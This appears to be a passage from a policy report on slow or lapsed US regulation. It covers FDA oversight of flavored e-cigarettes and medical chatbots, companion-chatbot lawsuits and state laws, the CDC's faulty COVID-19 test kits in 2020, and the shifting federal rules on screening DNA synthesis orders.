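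People on opposite sides of the argument use the same survey. In *Flavored vapes and pouches are abundant. Youth use is near record lows*, written for the libertarian Reason Foundation, Bentley (2026) argues that the fall in youth tobacco use makes flavor bans unnecessary. In *Pediatrics publishes 2025 NYTS results that highlight problems with FDA’s permissive policy*, Glantz (2026) accepts that use is falling but still thinks the FDA is too lenient. The survey ended in April 2025, so it cannot settle the argument over the FDA's later actions.

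On May 5, 2026, the FDA authorized its first fruit-flavored e-cigarettes, made by Glas. Each device works only near a phone on which the owner has verified their age with a government ID. The FDA had previously expected companies to show that a flavored product helped smokers more than a tobacco-flavored one. Perrone reported in *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026) that Glas's mango and blueberry pods did not meet that test, but the agency decided that the age lock made the test unnecessary.

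Three days later, the FDA made a broader change. In *Enforcement Priorities for Certain New Tobacco Products Marketed Without Premarket Authorization* (2026), it said it would generally not pursue e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches whose applications had passed an initial check for completeness. The agency conceded in the same document that selling them is illegal, but explained that it "lacks the resources to pursue enforcement against every product". Some of the officials who enforce the vaping rules learned of the policy only the night before, according to AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026). In July, health groups sued again, arguing that the policy repeats the one the court had overturned in 2019.

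The industry also complains about delays. The law gives the FDA 180 days to decide on an application, but the agency routinely takes much longer. Subsidiaries of Altria and R.J. Reynolds are challenging the review rule in court, arguing that illegal Chinese products fill the market while they wait, according to Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*. Anderson (2026) reports in *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule* that an appeals court in August overturned the FDA's denials of more than 1.2 million flavored products, calling the agency's standard a "de facto ban". On September 28 the FDA (2026) said it might replace the application rule, citing the "illicit and unregulated market" that had developed under it.

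Even after the FDA gained the legal power to act, it lacked the staff and procedures to review a huge number of products on time or keep illegal ones out of shops.

### When software is a medical device

The test that decided the *Sottera* case also decides whether the FDA can regulate a chatbot. Medical devices can include software, and the law defines them much as it defines drugs, by whether the maker intends them to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software, including programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle without reference to disease. It also excluded some programs that advise doctors, as long as the doctor can check the reasoning behind the advice. That exclusion does not cover software that gives a patient a diagnosis.

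A company that sells a chatbot to treat depression is selling a medical device, but a company that sells a general assistant or a companion chatbot can say it does not intend its product for medical use. If a user describes three months of misery and asks what is wrong, both products may give much the same answer. Regulators can consider evidence of intent beyond advertising, but under the FDA's rules, a company's knowledge that customers use its product medically is not enough on its own to establish that intent.

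Products are most likely to face review when their makers are open about their medical purpose. The FDA's list of authorized AI devices includes six aids for diagnosing autism, according to Moen in *can a chatbot diagnose you?* (2026). In *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (2026), Moen counted 1,614 entries on the list in September and found no generative AI product for a mental health condition. Generative AI composes new text or images and includes all the popular chatbots. Moen writes for an app maker, but anyone can check the list.

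On November 6, 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. The FDA asked the panel to consider hypothetical products, starting with a chatbot that a doctor might prescribe to an adult with depression. The committee could advise on how to test such a product and monitor it for harm after its release. But the discussion was about devices, and most people who talk to a chatbot about their mental health use one that nobody has submitted to the FDA as a device.

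In the newest federal step, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on August 18 asking how it should regulate medical devices with generative AI. The paper ranks risk by how independently a device acts and by how serious a wrong answer would be. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, providers and companies sent hundreds of comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, welcomed the approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but asked the FDA not to apply it to software outside the legal definition of a device. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports lawyers' doubts about whether the agency has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, since states license doctors.

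A discussion paper binds nobody. The FDA announced its plan for e-cigarettes in 2011 and had a regulation in force five years later.

### Companion chatbots

Other parts of government have moved faster on companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner. On September 11, 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test their chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from users' attention. The companies were Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC can demand this information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It can also sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices involving any product, but it usually does so after the harm has occurred.

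States passed their own laws, taking two approaches. In August 2025 Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. A company can avoid this law much as it avoids the FDA, by not calling its product therapy. New York and California regulate chatbots by what they can do. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers systems capable of "meeting a user's social needs", with exceptions such as customer service bots. This definition may prove too broad, but a company cannot escape it just by changing its advertising. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that they are not talking to a person and should take a break. Injured users can sue.

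Families have also gone to court. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots say. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at that early stage and let most of the case proceed. More families sued, and that November Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle several of the cases.

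Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). The bankruptcy created a further problem because the company might sell records of users' private conversations. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) describes the states' objections. In early December, a buyer bid over $32 million for the platform, subject to court approval. The company says that user data, except minors' data, will move to the new owner.

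The lawsuits forced changes at one company before any federal agency did. But they are a poor substitute for regulation, because a settlement sets no standard for other companies and a bankrupt company may be unable to pay the people it has harmed.

### What is known about the harm

The individual deaths are serious evidence that something can go wrong, but they cannot show how often it does. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (404 Media, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third of respondents had used AI as a companion, and 68 percent had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness.

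This does not show that chatbots make people lonely. Lonely people may be more likely to try one, or something else, such as moving to a new city, could lead to both. Gallup surveyed people without assigning them to use or avoid a chatbot. About 93 percent of the young people had at least one strong in-person friendship, which suggests that few were relying on AI for all their company. Following the same people for several years would show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first, and a randomized trial would be better still.

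There is also some evidence that chatbots can help. Heinz and colleagues, in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), gave 106 adults a chatbot built for therapy and put 104 on a waiting list. Symptoms of depression and anxiety fell more in the chatbot group. But the researchers had trained the chatbot on therapy dialogues, and staff read its messages and stepped in when needed. General assistants and companion apps have neither safeguard, so the trial shows little about the products most people use.

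### How far the e-cigarette comparison holds

E-cigarettes and companion apps are most alike in their legal position. NJOY avoided the drug rules by marketing its e-cigarettes for pleasure instead of treatment, and companion apps avoid the device rules because they are marketed for friendship or entertainment. Both products reached large numbers of young people before any federal agency had reviewed them. Both may also help some adults, which makes a simple ban hard to justify.

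E-cigarettes are a limited precedent for regulating chatbots. When the FDA lost in court over e-cigarettes in 2010, Congress had already passed another law that the agency could use, and the agency only had to write a regulation. No such law exists for a chatbot that its maker does not intend for medical use. Congress would have to pass one, and a company could then challenge it on free speech grounds that no e-cigarette maker had. A chatbot also changes with every update, so a review before release would soon be out of date, whereas an authorized e-cigarette stays the same.

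By 2009 scientists had known for decades that nicotine is addictive, so it was reasonable to expect problems from fruit-flavored e-cigarettes. Nobody has comparable evidence about how years of talking to a chatbot affect teenagers, and the effects could differ greatly between products. This uncertainty is a reason to be more cautious about restrictions than the FDA needed to be with e-cigarettes, and to start collecting evidence now, which nobody did with leaded gasoline after 1926.

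Chatbots may be easier to regulate than e-cigarettes in one respect. A few large companies, most of them American, run the most popular chatbots and can change them for all users in a day. The FDA has no comparable leverage over an e-cigarette factory in Shenzhen. Regulators would lose some of this advantage if people switched to models they can download and run themselves, much as teenagers switched from cartridge e-cigarettes to disposables.

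Markey and Budd's bill might not address any of this. It concerns the misuse of AI, chiefly to make weapons, and a lonely teenager who uses a companion chatbot as its maker intended is not obviously misusing it. HHS could still include the problem in its strategy if it read the bill broadly. It could then tell Congress which uses of chatbots fall outside the FDA's authority and what a law covering them would need to include.

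## A plan that failed in use: the first COVID-19 tests

When COVID-19 reached the United States in January 2020, the federal government had most of what it had lacked in responding to leaded gasoline and e-cigarettes. The virus was clearly dangerous, the FDA had legal power over tests for it, and the CDC had made tests in several earlier outbreaks. In 2019, officials had rehearsed a flu pandemic in an exercise called Crimson Contagion, and an international index had ranked the country the best prepared in the world. Yet for most of February, only a handful of laboratories outside the CDC could test for the virus, because the one authorized test was faulty and no one had arranged a backup.

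### From genome to test kit

China published the virus's genome on January 10. The CDC assigned the design of a test to its Respiratory Virus Diagnostic Laboratory, a research laboratory with no written procedures for manufacturing one. The laboratory had two or three scientists and a budget of $200,000 to $300,000 a year, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023). On January 15 its lead scientist asked for about 20 more people, including specialists in manufacturing and quality control, and got about 13, some of them part-time.

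The test used PCR, a standard method that copies chosen stretches of genetic material until there is enough to detect. Short pieces of DNA called primers mark where the copying starts, and another piece, called a probe, gives off light as the copies build up. The CDC chose three stretches of the virus's genetic material, called N1, N2 and N3. N1 and N2 were specific to the new virus. N3 also occurs in closely related coronaviruses, and the CDC included it as a backup in case mutations made the other two undetectable. If the test detected only one or two of the three, the result was inconclusive.

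The CDC had no samples of the virus at first, so the laboratory needed artificial viral material to check that the test worked. Outside manufacturers could not start making it for at least two weeks. The laboratory therefore pressed another CDC facility, which was already making the primers and probes, to make the viral material too. That facility would not normally do both at once in the same space, because a trace of viral material in the ingredients can cause a false signal, but it agreed and took strict precautions.

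The CDC confirmed the first US case on January 20. It sent the FDA a complete application for its test kit on February 3, received emergency use authorization on February 4, and began shipping kits on February 5. On February 6, a CDC scientist was still running final checks on a kit. According to KQED's *CDC Report*, an NPR story based on an internal review, laboratory officials knew that the kit had a high failure rate and decided not to recall it.

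### Nineteen days in February

State laboratories each had to confirm that the kit worked before using it on patients. They "spotted a problem almost immediately", Scott Becker, head of the Association of Public Health Laboratories, told Good Morning America. The kit was giving positive signals for samples that contained no virus.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022) describes what followed. On February 10 the CDC told the FDA that ten laboratories had reported trouble with N3, and two days later the number was 26. On February 15 the CDC told the FDA that some laboratories were also having trouble with N1, and began to consider letting them use the kits without the faulty part.

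Throughout this time, the FDA assumed that dozens of state laboratories were testing. It dealt with test developers, not the laboratories using the tests, and it learned from news reports that something was wrong. When it asked the CDC on February 21, the CDC said that seven of the more than 100 public health laboratories that had received the test were using it. The CDC assured the FDA that those seven and its own laboratory in Atlanta were meeting the country's needs.

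That was true only because the CDC had defined the need narrowly. It advised testing mainly people who had been to China or had been close to a known patient. On February 26 it confirmed an infection in a Californian with no such link. Her hospital said it had waited days for a test because she did not meet the criteria.

That same day, the FDA allowed laboratories to leave out N3 if it was the only part causing problems. Replacement kits reached the states by February 28. On February 29, nineteen days after the first reports, the FDA created a pathway for tests from other laboratories.

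### What was wrong with the kits

The kits had two separate faults, which CDC scientists described almost two years later. In *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV)*, Lee, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran the test repeatedly on plain water and read the genetic sequence of whatever it produced.

The N1 ingredients were contaminated. About a third of the sequences from the false N1 signals matched the virus except at four positions, where they matched a piece of artificial viral material that the CDC had made at about the same time. The contamination probably happened in the laboratory that checked the quality of the bulk ingredients, where the artificial material was also present.

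N3 had a design fault. The end of its probe could stick to the end of one of its primers, and the test then copied the joined pieces and gave off light with no virus present. Careful manufacturing would not have fixed this, since N3 ingredients from a commercial supplier also gave a false signal in 0.5 to 2 percent of water samples. The kits the CDC had shipped did so in 97 percent, but this probably overstates the problem in February 2020, because false signals became more common as the kits aged and some of those tested were 21 months old. The CDC's early checks may have missed the fault because they used fresh ingredients.

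An FDA official who visited the CDC's laboratories in late February had concluded that the design was sound and blamed contamination alone. Contamination was a cause, but the design was also flawed. The distinction mattered at the time because a new design would have needed a new authorization. N3, which the CDC had added as a backup, was the main component that stopped laboratories from using the rest of the test, and the test turned out to work well enough without it.

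### Why nobody caught the faults

The CDC had an all-hazards plan and a draft framework for scaling up its response, but neither covered how to develop a test. After the whole agency took over the response on January 21, it set up a laboratory task force, which passed progress reports to CDC leaders but had no say over the science. In practice, the lead scientist managed the test's development, did much of the work and then had to find out what had gone wrong.

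The CDC also used at least four versions of its quality checks: one for the first small batch, one in the application to the FDA, one for its own compliance office and one in the instructions to the states. Staff kept them in two incompatible computer systems and could not tell which was current. A quality manual for the agency's infectious disease laboratories had existed since 2013, but it set no deadline for adopting its standards, and this laboratory had not adopted them.

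Accounts differ on who was to blame. According to BuzzFeed News, a summary of the health department's own investigation criticized the small laboratory, while the outlet's reporters blamed decades of neglect by Congress, CDC leaders and several administrations. The January 15 staffing request supports the reporters' view, since the lead scientist had told managers what was missing three weeks before the kits shipped. But money was only part of the problem. Medical Xpress (2023) reported that a group of outside advisers found that experts in basic science, rather than certified clinical laboratory professionals, had made the clinical decisions. With the same people making those decisions, a larger staff might still have shipped kits before finishing the checks.

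### How the emergency declaration slowed other laboratories

In ordinary times, a certified hospital or university laboratory could design a test and use it on its own patients, and the FDA generally chose not to require approval. In a declared emergency, the FDA expected the same laboratory to get emergency use authorization first. The declaration of February 4, which let the CDC's test reach the states in days, therefore added a step for these laboratories. The FDA wanted this step because a wrong result matters more in an epidemic, when someone wrongly told they are healthy can infect many others.

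The step was hard to complete. Applicants had to show that their test worked, preferably on patient samples, but most developers could not easily get samples or an acceptable substitute until mid- to late March. Of 226 developers who told the HHS Office of Inspector General they had tried to get such material, 173 found it at least somewhat challenging. Many laboratories did not know they could apply. On February 24, the public health laboratories' association asked the FDA to let some of its members use their own tests immediately.

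Under the FDA's February 29 policy, qualified laboratories could begin testing once they had validated their own test and notified the agency, and they had 15 business days to submit a full application. The FDA also let them validate tests with fewer patient samples and more artificial ones. Seven laboratories notified the FDA within a week, 65 had done so by late March, and 245 by May 11.

Loosening the rules let some poor tests onto the market. On March 16 the FDA allowed companies to sell antibody tests, which show past infection, without authorization if they met certain conditions. By the end of April, 164 commercial antibody tests were on sale, and in May the FDA began requiring applications again. Nobody knows how many people used the bad tests or what harm they did.

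### The comparison with South Korea

South Korea found its first case on the same day as the United States. In *How Korea trounced U.S. in race to test people for coronavirus* (2020), Reuters described how Korean officials called more than 20 medical companies to a meeting on January 27, asked them for tests and promised quick approval. They approved the first test a week later, at about the time the FDA authorized the CDC's.

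| Mid-March 2020 | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, by Reuters's count | more than 290,000 | about 60,000 |
| Population | 52 million | 330 million |
| Tests per 1,000 people | 5.6 | 0.2 |

The faulty kits explain only part of this gap. South Korea had far more contacts to trace because of a huge outbreak in the city of Daegu in late February. In the United States, the CDC's contractors released over 5 million tests in the second week of March, but laboratories could use only a small share of them because they were running out of other supplies.

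South Korea had changed its law to allow emergency approval of companies' tests after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, in which 38 people died and testing was too slow. Disasters also led to the US drug laws of 1938 and 1962, but South Korea's reform was in place before the larger disaster of COVID-19.

### One supplier and no date for switching

Testing was delayed in February because it had a single point of failure, the CDC's test. The first batch of any new test might fail, but this failure stopped testing across the country because there was "no Federal plan to fill the gap", according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. The World Health Organization was distributing a different test, but the CDC had developed its own at the same time, partly because of US rules on approving tests. Private companies were also working on tests, but none had authorization before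 the end of February.

A second supplier reduces the risk of having no working test at launch. Suppose each new test has a one in five chance of failing. If two teams work independently, the chance that both fail is one in 25. The benefit is smaller if both teams depend on the same scarce samples or ingredients, as they might have in 2020. In *Public Health Preparedness* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, experts recommended contracts with outside developers to make first tests alongside the CDC.

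The government also had not decided in advance what would trigger a change of plan. Officials could have agreed in January that the FDA would let qualified laboratories use their own tests if a fifth of the state laboratories could not get the kit to work within a week. The reports of February 12 would have met that condition, 17 days before the FDA acted. The agreement would have added less than 17 days of full testing, because patient samples were scarce and few laboratories were ready, but it would have given laboratories a reason to get ready sooner.

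If infections double every three days, an outbreak grows about eightyfold in nineteen days, a tiny fraction of the half century the government took to deal with leaded gasoline. GAO cites modeling which suggests that measures such as lockdowns could have prevented cases and deaths if taken even a week or two earlier. With testing, officials would have known where the virus was spreading, though they might still not have taken those measures sooner.

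### The defense: it had worked before

Relying on the CDC was reasonable given past experience. The agency usually gets samples of a new disease before any company does. In 2009 it identified a new H1N1 influenza in mid-April, had an authorized test about two weeks later and was shipping kits at the start of May. Early in 2020, companies hesitated to spend money on a test for a disease that might disappear. The CDC also points out that it made a working COVID-19 test within two months of the genome's publication, faster than it had produced earlier tests.

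The 2009 precedent was a poor guide because a different laboratory was responsible for influenza. The CDC's influenza staff make a flu test every year, so they had manufacturing procedures and people who knew how to apply to the FDA. The lead scientist in 2020 borrowed their procedures and asked for their staff, but many of the procedures did not fit a coronavirus. The success in 2009 was good evidence that the CDC could make an influenza test quickly, but officials treated it as evidence about the whole agency.

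### What has changed since 2020

The CDC has fixed much of what went wrong in its own laboratories. At least three scientists who did not work on a new test must now review it before it leaves the agency. For its next test, which detected influenza and COVID-19 together, the CDC consulted outside experts and tried the test in three public health laboratories before finishing the design. It has since written down who runs its laboratories in an emergency. In 2022 HHS completed a plan for using private laboratories when demand surges. According to GAO, the CDC and its partners had recognized this need before the pandemic but had not made a plan to meet it.

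The CDC already had tests for the viruses in the next two outbreaks, so neither showed whether it can now make a test for an unfamiliar virus. When mpox, a relative of smallpox, spread in 2022, the CDC had a test for that family of viruses. The country had enough tests, but patients in some areas could not get one until commercial laboratories joined in. The first of those laboratories started on July 6, seven weeks after the first US case. Mpox was therefore a partial trial of bringing in other laboratories, which happened slowly. When H5N1 bird flu infected American dairy workers in 2024, KFF Health News reported in June that the CDC had been dealing with a glitch in its existing test since April, although the agency said the glitch had not harmed its response. In September 2024, the CDC signed contracts with five commercial laboratories to develop tests for new threats, a kind of backup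 it lacked in 2020.

The rules for other laboratories remain unsettled. In 2024 the FDA issued draft guidance on when it might allow unauthorized tests in an emergency. The next year a federal court in Texas ruled that tests laboratories design and run themselves are not medical devices the FDA can regulate. The ruling could spare hospitals the extra step they faced in February 2020, but it could also reduce protection against bad tests.

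GAO recommended in June 2025 that HHS write a national testing strategy and set up a regular forum where agencies, laboratories, hospitals and companies would plan together. All its recommendations were still open in August 2026. That month, HHS officials told GAO they were finalizing a testing framework and expected to deliver it in December 2026, almost seven years after the CDC shipped the first kits.

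## Policies that lapse between administrations: DNA synthesis screening and biodefense staff

Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump both wanted companies that sell custom-made DNA to check what they are selling and who is buying it. Biden's rule was due to take effect three months after he left office. Nine days after the due date, Trump told officials to rewrite it, and their version will not be fully in force until October 2027. The CDC's first COVID-19 test failed partly for technical reasons, but the largest DNA sellers have known how to screen orders for more than fifteen years. The federal effort to make all sellers screen orders has mainly lacked continuity, as has the White House staff responsible for it.

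### What DNA companies sell

Biologists can order custom DNA online. They submit a sequence, a string of letters representing the chemical units (nucleotides) that make up DNA, and a company builds the molecule and ships it. Some companies sell short single strands, and others sell double-stranded pieces as long as a gene or longer. Laboratories can also buy a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA on site. Researchers use custom DNA to develop vaccines, study diseases and improve crops.

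Commercial DNA synthesis could also help someone make a dangerous virus. In 2002, scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook built infectious poliovirus using its published sequence and DNA from a commercial supplier. The result did not surprise virologists, according to a history by three RAND researchers, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). But it changed the policy debate because it showed that controlling samples of a virus would not stop someone who could build it from its sequence.

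Someone must turn a genetic sequence into a physical molecule before it can infect anyone, whether the sequence comes from a public database or is newly designed by an AI model. Most people need a company or a purchased machine to do this, which is why *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) calls synthesis the key chokepoint for stopping misuse. A seller can check an order at this stage without knowing what software the customer used to design it.

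Screening cannot stop every attempt. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from scratch (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by the journal Science). Epstein and colleagues note that some researchers consider screening largely performative because funders and universities already oversee the laboratories that use synthetic DNA. That objection is reasonable when the buyer is a university virologist, but it does not apply to buyers who work outside such institutions.

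### How a seller checks an order

Under the federal guidance, sellers check both the customer and the sequence. They first confirm who the customer is and look for warning signs, such as an unusual method of payment or a stated purpose that does not fit the customer's job. For foreign orders, they also check government lists of barred customers.

Software then compares the ordered DNA, and the proteins it would produce, with databases of known sequences. It flags the order if the closest match is to a pathogen or toxin the government regulates. Dangerous organisms share many ordinary genes with harmless ones, so under the 2024 rules a sequence also found in an unregulated organism did not count as a "sequence of concern", as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains.

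A flagged order may be legitimate, since vaccine researchers need DNA from dangerous viruses. An expert reviews the match, and the seller asks the customer for evidence of a legitimate use. A customer with no employer or publications can offer references. If doubts remain, the seller can refuse the order and contact the FBI, which has weapons of mass destruction coordinators in its field offices. The 2010 guidance also asked sellers to keep records for eight years, the time limit for prosecuting someone who possesses a biological agent without a peaceful reason.

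The expert's time is the expensive part of screening. DNA has become much cheaper to make, but specialists have not become cheaper to employ, so screening takes up a growing share of the price. The main weakness of a voluntary system is that a company that skips screening can charge less than one that does it.

### From voluntary guidance to a condition of funding

HHS issued its first guidance on DNA synthesis screening in October 2010. The guidance was voluntary and covered only double-stranded DNA. The officials who planned it preferred guidance to a law because they could update guidance as the science changed and would not need a new regulatory system to enforce it.

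In 2004 Congress passed a badly written law that made it a crime, with a minimum sentence of 25 years, to produce the smallpox virus without authorization. The law defined the virus to include any derivative that shared more than 85 percent of its gene sequence, which arguably covered the virus used in the smallpox vaccine. DNA companies worried that filling an ordinary order might help someone commit a serious felony. In 2006 a federal advisory board on biosecurity recommended repealing the provision.

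HHS made little use of the flexibility that issuing guidance was supposed to provide. It had promised regular reviews, but the first serious attempt began in 2018 and stalled. The department tried again in August 2020 and published a revision in October 2023, thirteen years after the original. The new version covered RNA and single-stranded DNA as well as double-stranded DNA. It also asked sellers to screen for shorter dangerous sequences and for harmful sequences from organisms the government does not regulate.

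Voluntary screening worked fairly well among established companies. In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research center, found that most sellers complied. It recommended that the government require federally funded scientists to buy only from companies that screen. The advisory board had recommended the same thing in December 2006. If that counts as the first credible warning that voluntary screening was not enough, and if the current schedule holds, the government will have taken almost 21 years to act on it.

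Biden adopted the idea in his October 30, 2023, executive order on AI. The order directed OSTP to write a screening framework and agencies that fund research to require it. The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to develop technical standards, and the Department of Homeland Security was to design tests of how well screening worked.

OSTP published the framework in April 2024 and revised it that September. From April 26, 2025, federally funded scientists would have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from companies that followed it. Stricter checks would begin on October 13, 2026. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that about three-quarters of US customers for synthetic DNA receive federal funds, so the funding condition would have affected most of the market.

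The framework's weak point was enforcement, because companies only had to declare that they complied. Epstein and colleagues report that neither NIST nor Homeland Security had finished its part of the work when Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025.

### Eighteen months of uncertainty

Biden's order had created the framework, so revoking the order left the framework's legal standing in doubt. On May 5, 2025, Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research that gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The new order also called for a strategy, due that November, to extend screening to buyers who do not receive federal funding. Officials missed both deadlines.

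Scientists could not easily tell which rules applied in the meantime. Epstein and colleagues describe the May order as rescinding the framework, but the official notice, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, said only that agencies "will revise or replace" it. Some researchers thought the 2023 HHS guidance was back in effect, while others believed the framework had already canceled that guidance.

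In August 2026, a year after the deadline, a White House official defended the delay in a Washington Post story that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished. The official called Biden's policy inadequate and technically limited, despite the number of people who had worked on it, and said the administration was strengthening it. The criticism was partly fair, because the framework relied on companies to vouch for themselves. But the administration could have enforced the framework while writing a better one. That would have given buyers a clear rule from April 2025 and stricter checks from October 2026, a year before the replacement takes full effect.

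The gap may have done little immediate harm, since many of the largest sellers kept screening voluntarily, but it left companies that had never screened with no reason to start.

### The policy of November 2026

On November 5, 2026, 15 months late, the White House issued a new national policy on DNA synthesis screening. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that has long campaigned for screening, considers it stronger than the old policy in several ways and describes it in detail in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

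Scientists with federal life sciences funding will have to buy DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that NIST has verified. It must also verify customers, report orders that raise concerns and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers instead of relying on their own claims of compliance. New benchtop synthesizers must block any job that verified software has not authorized.

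Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

| Policy | Who has to follow it | How the government checks sellers |
|---|---|---|
| HHS guidance, 2010 and 2023 | Nobody | It does not |
| OSTP framework, 2024 | Buyers with federal life sciences funding, from April 2025 | Sellers declare that they comply |
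| National policy, November 2026 | Buyers with federal life sciences funding, fully from October 2027 | NIST verifies software and tests sellers |
| Senate bill S. 3741 (not law) | Everyone who sells to US buyers | Audits and surprise tests |

The policy does not cover anyone who does not take federal money, including private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals. An estimated 25 percent of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Many buyers without federal funding will use certified suppliers anyway, because a supplier that serves both groups may find it simpler to screen everyone. But a supplier with only privately funded customers has little reason to pay for screening. The policy was written in the hope that it would reach all orders, but it has no mechanism to ensure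 that.

It also does not cover benchtop machines already in use. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange them but does not require it, a gap that worries Gronvall.

Funding is also uncertain. NIST has about eleven months to write standards, verify software and test suppliers, but these duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that the money would arrive in time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the policy to create a lot of work for universities' biosafety officers.

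HHS wrote the 2010 and 2023 guidance, but under the new policy NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, will do most of the technical work. If HHS wrote the strategy that Markey and Budd want, the strategy would depend on Commerce for one of the main safeguards against AI-designed pathogens.

### What Congress has been asked to do

Markey and Budd each sponsored his own bill on gene synthesis screening in July 2023, the same month they introduced their first AI strategy bill, but neither screening bill became law.

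The main Senate bill now is S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced it on January 29, 2026. The bill would apply to anyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to any buyer in the United States, wherever the seller is based. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules and would have to update them at least every two years. The department would also keep the list of dangerous sequences and set up a confidential way for sellers to detect suspicious patterns across one another's orders.

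Inspectors would audit sellers and send them test orders at random. A court could order a company that broke the rules to pay up to $750,000, or an individual up to $500,000. To limit the burden on research, Commerce would let sellers offer universities with good records a faster review and would exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks. The bill does not authorize funding for these measures.

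The Senate sent S. 3741 to its Commerce Committee. H.R. 10197, a House bill with the same general purpose, was introduced on August 31 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*. Neither is law, and both will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to combine them and pass the result early in the next Congress.

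In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Microsoft AI (Mustafa Suleyman) signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory "this session" for both DNA and the machines that make it. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, helped organize the letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories also wanted sellers to record every order so that investigators could trace a threat that had passed the initial check. They suggested that states consider their own rules, based on existing federal and industry guidelines.

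The signatories called the evidence on how much AI adds to today's biological risk "genuinely mixed". They argued that screening would be worthwhile whatever one's view of AI, because scientists had recognized the danger decades earlier.

The AI executives had little to lose by asking Congress to regulate another industry. The signatures from DNA makers such as Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies are more persuasive, because those companies would have to follow the rules. However, a company that already screens would also benefit if its cheaper rivals had to do the same, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that regulation could entrench large companies and disadvantage small ones. They suggest that public NIST standards and a competitive market in screening services would help smaller sellers comply.

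Action by Congress would also affect sellers abroad. American buyers make roughly 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, so few large foreign companies would want to give up the US market. The European Union may act first. In December 2025 it began considering a law that would require every seller in its territory to conduct screening, with fines of up to 5 percent of a company's annual global revenue. The EU expects to adopt the law in 2027.

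### The White House biosecurity staff

By the end of Biden's term, as many as 30 people at the White House worked on biosecurity, former officials told The Washington Post in a story that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished. These staff members coordinated the agencies that deal with biological hazards and advised senior officials on science. The team shrank rapidly after Trump returned to office, and at times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity.

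A changing group of substitutes did some of the work. It included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-time employee from RAND, two CIA staff members with little expertise in the field, and an Air Force doctor. The administration also closed a health security unit at the National Security Council and broke up parts of Homeland Security and the intelligence director's office that had dealt with biological threats.

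These details come from a few former officials who spoke anonymously, and people who built a team may overestimate what the country lost when it closed. However, several of the officials had worked for both presidents, and the White House did not answer questions about the staffing changes. A White House official said only that the administration's commitment to addressing AI and biological risks was "clear and ongoing", and that the administration had been developing policy for more than a year.

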